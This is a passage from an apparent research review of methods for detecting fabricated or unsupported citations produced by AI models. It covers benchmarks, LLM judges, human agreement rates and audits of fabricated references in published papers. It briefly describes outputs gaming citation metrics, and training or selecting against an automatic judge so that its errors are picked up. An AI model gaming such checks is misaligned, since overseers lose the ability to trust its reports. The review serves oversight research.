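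Telling the models today's date might stop them from rejecting papers for that reason, but they would still lack knowledge of recent work. The researchers tried a prompt that reminded models of their training cutoff and told them to answer "uncertain" when they could not recall a paper. GPT-5.1 then stopped wrongly flagging recent papers, but mostly because it answered "uncertain" for 94 percent of them. It also did so for 53 percent of the older ones. Sonnet 4.6 was more selective, answering "uncertain" for 49 percent of the recent references and 9 percent of the older ones. Databases have no training cutoff, but several take weeks or months to add new papers. These gaps matter for research assistants because people often use them to find the latest work.

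### A two-stage checker

Kim and colleagues got their best results by running bibtex-updater first and sending only the references it could not settle to a language model with search tools. They detected 99.0 percent of the bad references, with a false-positive rate of 3.7 percent, when they used Sonnet 4.6 in the second stage and counted any reference still unsettled as bad.

They call this an upper bound because they developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark. The benchmark's error types partly mirror the checks that bibtex-updater runs, so the program may do worse on errors it wasn't designed to find. An audit of the labels provides some evidence against outright circularity. The researchers found 52 real papers that they had wrongly marked as bad, and bibtex-updater had accepted 40 of them.

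How they chose the good references may matter more. They included a real paper only after finding its title in at least two databases and confirming its DOI, if it had one. They acknowledge that this favours any checker that relies on databases.

The language model, Sonnet, contributed almost nothing on this test, because a reference that the databases could not confirm was nearly always bad. In the first stage, bibtex-updater settled 882 of the 1,119 references and passed the other 237 to Sonnet. At least 216 of those 237 were bad. Sonnet accepted only two of the 237, called 151 bad and left 84 undecided. Flagging all 237 without asking any model would have given practically the same result, about 99 percent detection with 4 percent false positives.

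That would not hold in a field where database records are harder to match. On 152 real biomedical papers from 2021 to 2023, bibtex-updater left 71 percent undecided, so flagging every undecided reference would have rejected most of them. The language model did help here. Together, the two stages classified every real paper, wrongly flagging 18.9 percent, and detected 97.5 percent of the bad references.

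### When fabricated references are rare

Suppose a conference runs Gemini 2.5 Pro over 10,000 references, of which 200 are fabricated. The model flags 47.6 percent of the fabricated references, or about 95. It also flags 5.0 percent of the 9,800 good references, or 490. About 95 of its 585 flags are therefore correct, a precision of about 16 percent.

Kim and colleagues treat this 2 percent rate as realistic for a conference, but say the evidence for it is loose. The rate is probably too high, because GPTZero found fabricated references in about 1 percent of accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers, and each paper has dozens of references.

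If 0.39 percent of the 10,000 references are fabricated, there are 39 fabrications. Gemini finds about 19 of them and wrongly flags about 498 good references, so fewer than 4 percent of its flags are right. Gemini performs no worse than before, but there are fewer fabrications to find and almost as many good references to flag by mistake.

The general relation is easiest to see in odds:

odds that a flag is right = (detection rate / false-positive rate) × (bad references / good references)

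The first ratio is 0.476 / 0.050, or about 9.5, for Gemini, but only 1.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A flag from DeepSeek is therefore only weak evidence against a reference, despite its high detection rate. The table shows the same calculation for other checkers.

| Checker | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Flags that are right if 200 in 10,000 are bad | Flags that are right if 39 in 10,000 are bad |
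|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages, with Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% | 9% |
| bibtex-updater alone | 82.0% | 5.1% | 25% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro from memory | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 from memory | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% | 2% |
| DOI lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 from memory | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% | 0.5% |

Even the best result in these rows is too poor for automatic rejection, since most of the accused authors would be innocent. But flags can still be useful when most of them are wrong. At the lower rate, looking up Gemini's 517 flagged references would turn up 19 fabrications, while looking up 517 random references would turn up two on average. At three minutes each, checking the flagged references would take about 26 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 10,000. Checking only the flagged references would miss the other 20 fabrications. False alarms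 matter less to an overseer of a research assistant than to a conference, because looking up a good reference takes only a few minutes and accuses nobody.

### Clean references and messy ones

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on two sets of references. The first contains 3,586 real references and 2,500 bad ones made by altering titles, authors and other details. The second, collected from real manuscripts and other scholarly sources and checked by hand, contains 2,889 good references and 467 bad ones.

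Their own checker reads references from a PDF and first looks for each one among references it has already verified. If it finds no close match, it searches the web, then searches scholarly sources such as Google Scholar only if the web results do not confirm the work. A language model compares the reference with the search results, following written rules. Titles must match word for word apart from punctuation and similar details, while years may differ by up to two when a preprint later became an article. The checker detected 97.1 percent of the bad references in the generated set, with a false positive rate of 3.8 percent, and 95.1 percent in the real-world set, with a false positive rate of 5.2 percent. At the real-world rates, if 2 percent of references were bad, only about 27 percent of those it flagged would be bad.

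Other checkers' false-positive rates varied far more between the two sets. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 good references in the generated set but 1,379 of the 2,889 in the real-world set, or 48 percent. GPTZero's false-positive rate rose from 17 to 47 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 94 to 26 percent.

Shi and colleagues nevertheless describe the two sets as consistent. Their statistical evidence is that GPTZero detected 72.4 percent of the bad references in each set. This comparison leaves out the good references, where the checkers' behaviour changed most. A conference that had tested GPT-5.2 only on the generated set would have expected no false alarms, but the model would then have wrongly flagged nearly half of the good references.

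Untidy formatting in real manuscripts may account for some of the change, but it would not explain why Claude improved. Another possible cause is that the models did not always search. When the researchers tried commercial chatbots through their web interfaces, explicit instructions to look references up did not reliably produce a verifiable search. A model that sometimes searches and sometimes answers from memory has a different error rate in each case.

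### What counts as a hallucinated citation

Most people would agree that a reference to a paper nobody wrote is hallucinated, but they are less likely to agree about a reference to a real paper that names the wrong conference. Shi and colleagues use a broad definition, under which a missing author or wrong venue can make a reference hallucinated. Kim and colleagues report that ICML's 2026 instructions are much narrower and apply only when no document with a similar title can be found. ICLR, another machine learning conference, groups nonexistent works with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information".

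The choice of definition changes which checker looks best. Four of the 14 error types in HALLMARK involve real works with wrong details, such as a preprint cited as a conference paper. These four types make up about a quarter of the bad references. Kim and colleagues scored 20 checker configurations under three definitions. The score measures agreement with the correct verdicts and is 1 for a perfect checker and about 0 for guessing.

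| Treatment of the four types | Two stages, with Sonnet 4.6 | bibtex-updater alone |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the checker should flag | 0.941 | 0.738 |
| Left out of the test | 0.936 | 0.845 |
| Good references the checker should accept | 0.668 | 0.688 |

Under the third treatment, bibtex-updater ranks first and 16 of the 20 configurations change rank. The two-stage checker loses more because it flagged 99 percent of these references, while bibtex-updater alone flagged 60 percent.

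The disagreement probably extends to at least some of the other ten types. The paper says that these concern works that do not exist, but for at least six of them, its instructions have a program take a real reference and change one field, for example by inserting a dead DOI, an invented venue or a date five years ahead. Some of the "hard" title errors are just a missing hyphen or a switch from American to British spelling. A reader could find most of these works in a minute, and ICML's rule would not count these references as hallucinated.

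The narrow definition is more useful for this check when someone is overseeing a research assistant, because a reader who can identify the work can open it and see whether it supports the claim. Wrong details are still worth recording, since they may mean the assistant wrote the reference from memory.

### How mechanical the check is

Under the narrow definition, the check is nearly mechanical in a field that databases cover well. Kim and colleagues ran bibtex-updater on 341 references to journal articles. Two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had written the references on 42 topics, and two researchers had earlier checked them by hand. Without using a language model, bibtex-updater flagged all 139 references to works that did not exist, but it also wrongly flagged 7.6 percent of the correct references. It caught only 3 of the 12 references that listed the wrong authors for a real article.

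GPT-4's bad references were harder to catch than GPT-3.5's because fewer were invented and more were real articles with wrong details. If that trend continues, existence checks will flag fewer references as models improve, and whether the remaining errors are flagged will depend more often on which definition the checker uses.

Databases will always lack some reports, books and recent papers, so a checker needs a third verdict, "not found", for references that a person then has to look for elsewhere. Developers of research assistants can avoid much of this manual searching by having the assistant save the address and identifier of every document it opens. The checker then only has to confirm that the reference describes the document correctly, without searching for it.

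## Tests of whether a judge can tell that a source supports a claim

A database can usually settle whether a cited work exists, but judging whether the work supports a claim requires interpreting both texts. Human readers therefore have to supply the correct answers for these tests. Automated judges now catch most clear contradictions, but they also reject many good citations. Human readers disagree often enough that it can be hard to tell which judge is best.

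### What "attributable to a source" means

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a common definition of support, which it calls Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement s is attributable to a source P if a "generic hearer" would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s". A false statement can therefore count as attributable if the source contains the same error.

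The main example is the statement that George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source paragraph gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968. It doesn't give his age at the time, but a reader can work it out, so the statement is attributable. If the system had written only "He was 25 years old", a judge would first have to restore the full statement from the context. A sentence whose meaning stays unclear even in context fails the test.

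The generic hearer is an idealisation, and real readers differ in what they know. For example, a paragraph might give the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. That paragraph supports the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes only if the reader knows that these three films make up the trilogy.

### Entailment models and language-model judges

A natural language inference classifier, or entailment model, checks a citation by testing whether the source (the premise) implies the claim (the hypothesis). Many researchers have used TRUE for this, an 11-billion-parameter model that outputs 1 if the source implies the claim and 0 otherwise.

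A language-model judge gets the same two texts along with written instructions, which have to settle points that the AIS definition leaves open. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which concerns quotations from clinical guidelines, tells its judge to use no outside knowledge, to answer "contradicted" if the quotation contradicts even one point of the claim, and to choose the harsher verdict when it can't decide between two. Another developer could reasonably tell the judge to choose the more lenient verdict, and the same answers would then score higher.

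### Citation recall and citation precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced a benchmark called ALCE that uses TRUE to score the citations in a whole answer. It has two measures:

- citation recall = statements fully supported by their cited passages taken together / all statements
- citation precision = citations that pass the test below / all citations

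A citation passes if the statement's cited passages together support it and the citation is not "irrelevant". It is irrelevant if it does not support the statement alone and the statement's other citations support it without it. (This precision measures the assistant's citations, while the precision of flags measures a checker's warnings.)

Suppose an answer contains four statements.

| Statement | Sources cited | What the sources support | Recall | Precision |
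|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | Source 1 alone supports A; source 2 alone does not | 1 | 1 for source 1, 0 for source 2 |
| B | 3 | Source 3 does not support B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 4 and 5 | The two support C only together | 1 | 1 for each |
| D | None | Nothing to check | 0 | No citation to score |

Citation recall is 2/4 and citation precision is 3/5. If source 2 also supported A by itself, precision would rise to 4/5. If source 2 supported half of A, ALCE would still score that citation 0, because TRUE has no label for partial support. Gao and colleagues' human annotators gave credit for partial support, so they would have given the same answer a precision of 4/5.

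Gao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which shows in their comparison of automatic and human verdicts. The two matched 85.1 percent of the time for recall but only 77.6 percent for precision. The annotators agreed with 66.1 percent of ALCE's judgments that a citation was irrelevant. The formula can have an even larger effect. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same GPT-3.5 answers with ALCE's formula and a revised one, and precision rose from 39.5 to 72.3 percent with the revised formula while recall barely changed.

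Gao and colleagues also looked at ways to raise the score without improving the answer. A program that copied the first two sentences of the top search result and cited that result scored 98.7 percent on both measures, but it gave fewer than half as many correct answers as ChatGPT. ALCE therefore scores correctness separately.

Choosing the ChatGPT answer with the highest automatic citation recall out of four raised that recall by 8.6 points on one set of questions, from 75.3 to 83.9 percent, but recall as judged by people rose by only 4.6 points. Nearly half of the apparent gain came from choosing answers that TRUE, the automatic judge, wrongly approved. On a second set, people confirmed most of the gain. Training a model against such a judge would select for its errors far more strongly than choosing among four answers does.

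### Benchmarks for the judges

*Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 judged about 85 percent of citations correctly. The answers containing those citations came from Microsoft's Bing, which also ran on GPT-4, and the paper warns that this overlap may have biased the result.

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combined seven datasets and reduced their labels to "attributable" and "not attributable", with equal numbers of each. Judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages performance on the two labels, so random guessing would score about 50 percent. After training on 13,000 examples, GPT-3.5 scored around 80 percent, but it scored 61 percent on questions written by specialists in their own fields. Telling the model to be stricter mostly replaced wrong acceptances with wrong rejections.

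In 66 percent of the 321 GPT-3.5 errors examined, the model had missed or misread a detail. For example, it accepted that a man "became a traitor" because the source described a party leader who fell out of favour. Another 26.8 percent arose because the human annotators had more information than the model, such as the whole web page when the model had only an excerpt.

One of their examples shows how hard it can be to tell whether a human label or a model's judgment is wrong. The claim was that Ireland last qualified for the football World Cup in 2002. According to the excerpt, Ireland's next possible appearance was in 2026, and it had not reached the finals since a campaign "24 years earlier". The annotators had marked the claim as attributable, and GPT-3.5 had rejected it. Li and colleagues concluded that the excerpt couldn't establish the claim. But 24 years before 2026 is 2002, so the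 excerpt does support the claim and the annotators' label was correct.

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SourceCheckup, a pipeline that uses GPT-4 to check whether sources support medical statements. GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88 percent of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many sources the doctors approved. If they approved 80 percent, a judge that approved everything would agree with them 80 percent of the time.

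Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *CiteEval* that entailment is the wrong standard. For example, a science-fiction script may entail a statement about inertia, but a physics textbook would be a better source. Some sentences need no citation, because they repeat the question or draw a conclusion from earlier sentences. Statement D in the example above might be one of these, but ALCE would count it as a failure.

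CiteEval's annotators rated citations from 1 to 5 after reading all the retrieved passages, including the uncited ones. Their ratings correlated at 0.73 with CiteEval's automatic score and at about 0.41 with a score based on entailment. The first correlation is higher partly because the annotators and the automatic score followed the same principles. The result shows that a language model can apply a richer standard than entailment, but not that everyone should adopt it.

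### Finding the right source

Another group of tests hides the citation and has the judge identify the missing paper. *CiteME* (Press, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2024) contains 130 excerpts from machine learning papers, each with one missing reference. It excludes another 124 that GPT-4o could answer from memory. Language models without search tools found the right paper for 4.2 to 18.5 percent of the excerpts, apart from GPT-4o, which in one setup scored zero by design. An agent built on GPT-4o that could search and read papers found 35.3 percent. Human experts, with at most two minutes per excerpt, found 69.7 percent.

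The gap closed within about a year. *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) let its agent search inside papers and request the text around an excerpt. The agent reached 45.1 percent with GPT-4o and 68.1 percent with DeepSeek-R1, a newer model.

CiteME tests whether a model can find the paper the original author cited. Other papers may support the sentence equally well, but CiteME doesn't accept them. Choi and colleagues also used the excerpts to test GPT-4o as a judge of whether a paper supports a claim. It accepted no wrong citations, but it accepted only 16 to 17 percent of the correct ones when it had the abstract and 36 to 38 percent when it had the full text. With a checker this strict, an overseer would have to review most of the good citations as well as the bad ones.

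### A checker for Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors have millions of citations to check and too little time, which is much the same problem that someone overseeing a research assistant faces. In *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI*, Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues (2022) built a tool called SIDE to help them. It splits a cited page into passages, scores how well each one supports the claim, and uses the highest score as the score for the page. It also searches 134 million web pages for alternatives and suggests one if it scores higher than the existing source. The researchers trained SIDE on existing Wikipedia citations, assuming that most of them were sound.

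SIDE puts the most doubtful citations first instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. To test the ranking, the researchers mixed citations that editors had marked as failing verification with citations from Wikipedia's best articles. When they set the threshold to catch 15 percent of the failed citations, about 90 percent of the citations SIDE flagged had failed verification. Part of the task was easy because many failed citations linked to a newspaper's home page instead of an article, so just counting the parts of the web address also worked very well.

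Among the 10 percent of citations that SIDE rated most doubtful, crowd workers preferred its suggested replacement 70 percent of the time. However, the workers often disagreed about whether a source cited on Wikipedia contained enough evidence. Their agreement was 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Results from 2026

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models as judges on 624 claim-source pairs from an AI-written report on 25 subjects. They had altered about 60 percent of the claims, for example by changing "infinite" to "finite" in the definition of a Taylor series. The judges rejected about 86 percent of the subtlest alterations and nearly all of the plain negations.

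The models rejected good citations more often than they accepted bad ones. Their scores for recognising supported claims ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect, and the differences were within the margin of error. But models with similar scores made very different mistakes. The table shows detection rates calculated from the published scores and error rates, applied to a report in which 20 of every 100 citations are bad.

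| Judge | Score | Bad citations flagged | Good citations flagged | Flags that are right if 20 in 100 are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.67 | 86% | 18% | 54% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.65 | 98% | 47% | 34% |

An overseer with little time would probably prefer the first judge, and one who must not miss errors would prefer the second. Newer models may do better than either. Price did not predict quality well in this test, although the most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest.

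The answer key is not fully independent of the judges it was used to test. Six language models labelled every pair, and a person reviewed the labels and settled disagreements. Two of the six were also among the eight judges tested. Leung and colleagues argue that this overlap does not drive their findings, but the reviewer could easily have missed an error that all six models shared.

The number of good citations is also puzzling. If 40 percent of the claims were unaltered, roughly 250 pairs should have been sound, but the key lists only about 115 as sound. Either the report had many bad citations before anyone altered it, or the key is too strict.

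*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) finds that checking whether a legal authority supports a claim remains hard even when the authority is real and the judge knows which one it is. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) lists known weaknesses of language-model judges, including favouring their own output, reacting to length and contradicting themselves.

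A judge also needs something to check citations against. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), three models rated how verifiable clinical answers were without reference data on the citations. They agreed with each other slightly less often than chance would predict. They seem to have rated whether an answer looked well referenced, and fabricated references can easily make an answer look that way.

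### How often human readers agree

The table compares how consistently people made judgements of this kind. Kappa and alpha correct for chance agreement, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at the level expected by chance. The plain percentages are uncorrected.

| Study | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rashkin and colleagues | Whether the source supports everything in a text | Alpha 0.69 to 0.79 (88 to 92%) |
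| Xu and colleagues | Citation quality from 1 to 5 | Alpha 0.77 |
| Choi and colleagues | Whether alternative citations are appropriate | 73% |
| *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* | Whether a cancer paper's title and abstract support a fact | 0.36 to 0.43 |
| Petroni and colleagues | Whether a passage has full, partial or no evidence | Kappa 0.11 |

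Training probably explains much of the range in agreement. Rashkin and colleagues employed nine full-time annotators, who practised on pilot examples and received feedback. Xu and colleagues ran three pilot rounds to clarify their instructions. Petroni and colleagues used crowd workers. But knowing the subject is not enough to ensure high agreement, since the experts who checked the cancer summaries also agreed only moderately.

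High agreement can also mean that annotators have learned the same habits. When two of the paper's authors judged 100 of Rashkin and colleagues' examples, the annotators' agreement with them was lower, at 0.54 to 0.61. Most disputes involved vague wording. One answer said that John Mayer had created a charitable fund, but the source's sentence about its creation gave only his surname. The annotators, unlike the two authors, accepted this as support.

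A group of language models can be more reliable than its individual members. The cancer study had five models check the same facts. Agreement with its expert panel was highest, at a kappa of 0.67, when the study required four of the five models to accept a fact.

People and models both have trouble with partial support. *Peerify* (2026) sorts claims from peer reviews into four categories. In a set of 300 claims that people had checked, "partially supported" was the largest category, with 107. The best model with access to the full text, a small one called Qwen3-8B, scored 37.7 percent. Answering "partially supported" every time would have scored 35.7 percent, and Qwen3-8B tended to overuse that answer. A yes-or-no test hides this difficulty by forcing each partially supported claim into one category or the other.

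### Ambiguous labels and model rankings

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured how much bad labels affect the results. They took examples from 14 benchmarks and had a language model remove statements that nobody could verify as written, such as one beginning with an unexplained "This". This step removed about 42 percent, and further filtering left 1,749 examples.

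Four language models then judged these examples. When a model disagreed with the label and three further checks found its reasoning sound, two of the researchers reviewed the case by hand. The model was wrong in only 68 of the 344 cases they reviewed. The label was wrong in 117, and the other 159 were ambiguous. Across the whole collection, 6.7 percent of the labels were wrong and 9.1 percent of the examples were ambiguous. The researchers agreed with each other on only 52.4 percent of the reviewed cases in the first round.

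Most of the ambiguity came from incomplete context or wording with more than one reasonable meaning. Other cases depended on background knowledge, such as that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. Others depended on rounding, such as whether a source that gives 1,000.3 supports a claim of 1,000.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of the judges. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, fell from second place to fifth, and OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second.

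The cleaning method may have exaggerated this change. Seo and colleagues reviewed a label only if at least one of four large language models disagreed with it, so every correction moved the answer key towards the verdict of at least one of those models. The researchers left the four out of the ranking, but o1 probably reasons more like them than MiniCheck does. The estimate of 6.7 percent is also probably too low, because wrong labels that all four models accepted were not reviewed.

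Eleven of the 12 general-purpose models performed better as judges when shown nine worked examples. This suggests that some of their errors occurred because the standard was unclear without examples.

### Consequences for the test case

Citations appealed to oversight researchers partly because someone could establish the right verdict without relying on the model. When the question is whether a source supports a claim, this is possible only if both the claim and the source are clear. At the error rates Seo and colleagues reported, even a perfect judge would agree with only about 89 percent of the original labels if it matched half of the ambiguous ones by chance.

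Random errors in the key also make a good oversight method look less useful than it is. If a judge is right with probability a and the key is wrong with probability e, then for yes-or-no verdicts with independent errors:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Suppose a method raises overseers' true accuracy from 80 to 90 percent, and the answer key is wrong 10 percent of the time. Their measured accuracy rises from 74 to 82 percent, so the experiment shows a gain of 8 points instead of 10. A larger sample would still show that the method works.

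Errors shared by the answer key and the AI helper are more dangerous than random ones, because a larger sample does not help. If language models wrote the answer key, a helper from the same family may look accurate because it makes the same mistakes. An overseer who correctly rejects its advice would then be marked wrong.

Planted errors avoid much of this problem if someone has first confirmed that the original claim matches its source. For natural errors, researchers could have several trained readers independently label each pair of a claim and its source, with partial support as a separate verdict, and report results for disputed pairs separately. They could use the clear pairs to test whether a method helps people find errors. Because disputed pairs have no right answer to score against, researchers could only use them to test whether the method helps people notice that the evidence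 is unclear.

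## Audits of published papers for fabricated references

Preprint moderators, editors and expert reviewers have usually had a chance to check a scientific paper before it appears in a journal or conference, and looking up a reference requires none of their expertise. Audits of published papers consistently show that fabricated references have multiplied since 2023, but their estimates of the rate differ by a factor of about twenty.

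### Counting the excess

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities), and from a 10 percent sample of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

The audit looked up each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and found a match for 95.1 percent. It then used a language model to remove entries that were not academic works, repaired badly extracted titles, and searched Google Scholar for the 1.54 percent still unmatched.

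Some references that fail all these searches are real works that the databases lack, so the researchers did not call any single reference fabricated. The unmatched share had been fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and they took that level as the ordinary rate of error:

estimated fabricated references = unmatched references − number expected at the earlier rate

Suppose 1 percent of references (an invented figure) went unmatched before 2023 and 1.39 percent do now. Of every 100,000 references, 1,390 are now unmatched. The method attributes 390 of these to fabrication but can't show which ones, so any one of the 1,390 has a 28 percent chance of being fabricated.

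| Collection | Estimated share of references fabricated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend held until December, the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers must have extrapolated from their sample. The high SSRN rate is based on the fewest references, about 40,000 in August if the rate and the count are both right, compared with about 860,000 for arXiv.

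Fabricated references are spread thinly across papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to a tenth of the list) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half their references unmatched rose by only 0.1 points.

### What the excess can attribute to AI

The timing and the pattern across papers are good evidence that language models caused much of the rise. Papers whose abstracts show more signs of AI-assisted writing have more unmatched references, and the same holds across arXiv's subfields, with a correlation of 0.44.

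The excess of unmatched references after 2022 is weaker evidence for the exact number of fabrications. Anything else that made references harder to match in that period also raises the estimate, such as more output from paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) or slower indexing of new work. Other errors lower the estimate. The method matches only titles, so it misses a real title with invented authors. It also accepts a title that several papers cite, so a fabrication that other authors copy can count as real. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only because someone cited them. And if AI tools have made ordinary typing errors rarer, the old error rate is too high a baseline. The researchers think their estimate is very likely too low, which is plausible but hard to confirm from totals alone.

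The excess also doesn't show which kind of tool was responsible. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search and research assistants may explain the delay. Slow publication could explain the delay in journals but not in preprints. But Tay, a university librarian, tested 100 references from specialised academic search tools and found that the tools almost never invent sources, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. Much of the rise may therefore come from general chatbots, including those that authors use only to format a reference list.

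### What moderators and reviewers let through

Zhao and colleagues also obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, an estimated 2.2 percent of the references in rejected manuscripts were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. But the team estimates that 78.8 percent of fabricated references pass moderation. If both figures describe the same period, rejected manuscripts contained about 6 percent of all references and 21 percent of the fabricated ones. Moderators therefore did better than chance at filtering out fabricated references, although arXiv does not design its moderation to audit reference lists. Manuscripts with fabricated references probably have other faults that moderators notice.

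The researchers traced the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references. An estimated 85.3 percent of the fabricated references remained in the published versions. This figure excludes papers that journals rejected, perhaps because of their references. It may also include some real works missing from the databases, which nobody had reason to remove. But even a much lower figure would mean that most fabrications remain after editing and peer review. More prestigious journals were not consistently better at removing them, except at the very top.

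### The *Lancet* audit and its units

In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published another large audit as a letter to *The Lancet* (beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* reprints most of it). The audit covers nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. A program compared each reference with the record under its number in PubMed, an index of biomedical articles. A language model then screened out harmless differences, such as shortened titles. The researchers called a reference fabricated only if they couldn't find it in any of four databases. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

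News reports mix two ways of expressing the result.

| Measure | 2023 | First seven weeks of 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with at least one fabricated reference | 1 in 2,828, or 3.5 per 10,000 | 1 in 277, or 36 per 10,000 | 10 times |
| Fabricated references per 10,000 papers | About 4 | 56.9 | 14 times |

The second measure is higher because some papers contain several fabrications. The "12-fold" increase in many headlines is based on this measure, but only runs to the end of 2025, when the rate was 51.3. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026), a Chinese article on recent retractions, mistakes the second measure for the first and reports that 57 in 10,000 papers are affected.

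Neither measure is comparable with Zhao and colleagues' percentages, which are shares of references. The *Lancet* audit checked about 39 references per paper, so 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers is about 0.013 percent of references. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central is 0.27 percent, about twenty times as high.

Most of the gap probably exists because Topaz and colleagues checked only the 77 percent of references that had a PubMed number. A work that doesn't exist has no number of its own, so the audit included it only if a person or a publisher's software had attached another article's number. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* made this point and listed nine apparent fabrications in one materials science paper that the audit could not have covered. The researchers found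 that 91 percent of a sample of 500 flags were right, but they didn't measure how many fabrications they missed. The *Lancet* figures are therefore better evidence of a steep rise in fabricated references than of their current level.

### NeurIPS 2025

The NeurIPS case is harder to excuse because the conference's reviewers study the systems that invent references. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers. They listed 100 fabricated references, each confirmed by a person, in 53 papers (1.1 percent of those scanned), though their report also gives the number of papers as 51. At least three reviewers had read each paper.

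The true share is probably higher. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) found that roughly one in twenty NeurIPS 2025 papers had at least two likely fabricated references. They also found some in award-winning papers from the conferences they examined. Part of the difference may be that they counted likely fabrications, while Shmatko and colleagues listed only those a person had confirmed.

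Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 references by type. Two thirds were entirely invented, and 27 mixed real and false details. He argues that reviewers missed them because the titles sounded right and some links led to real, unrelated papers. That may explain some cases, but anyone reading the reference lists attentively would have noticed the reference credited to "John Smith and Jane Doe", the one that listed its author as "Firstname Lastname", and the identifiers ending in "XXXX".

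### New rules and the risk of false accusations

The NeurIPS board said the conference had already told its 2025 reviewers to flag hallucinations (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). It added that a bad reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper, since the author may have asked a model only to format a citation. Shmatko and colleagues write that both NeurIPS and ICLR treat fabricated citations as grounds for rejection. GPTZero's chief executive told Goldman that ICLR hired the company to check future submissions after it found 50 fabricated citations in papers under review for ICLR 2026.

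*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with fabricated references, mainly among accepted papers, at six recent natural language processing conferences, most of them run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Sakai and colleagues could not tell how often authors had ignored reviewers' requests for corrections, because ACL restricts access to review materials.

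arXiv announced the harshest penalty in May 2026. As FlowingData (2026) reports, authors face a one-year ban if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. After the ban, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East adds, another outlet must accept their papers before arXiv will. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale.

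Journals' policies on fabricated references vary more. *Science* says it already checks references automatically and has found no fabrications in its published papers, according to 李 and 梅. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns papers to their authors if they contain suspect references, and usually rejects papers in which more than a small proportion of the references are suspect. PLOS was still exploring automatic screening and does not treat every fabricated reference as misconduct, because misconduct requires intent. Two former editors of medical journals want journals to retract any paper with a fabricated reference. Topaz favors correcting papers in which one or two fabrications are incidental and retracting those whose conclusions depend on them. At the time of his audit, publishers had neither corrected nor retracted more than 98 percent of the affected papers.

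Harsher penalties make false accusations more harmful. At 91 percent precision, about 360 of the 4,046 references in the *Lancet* audit would be wrongly labelled. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, found that most suspicious references had mismatched details or other ordinary irregularities. Manual checks confirmed 30 fabrications in 14 papers. GPTZero told Goldman that its tool is more than 99 percent accurate, but in Shi and colleagues' test the tool flagged 47 percent of the good references from real manuscripts. Even the *Lancet* letter could have looked suspicious. A reader told Retraction Watch that the journal's Google Scholar links found no match for two of the letter's ten references.

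### A retraction and a consultancy report

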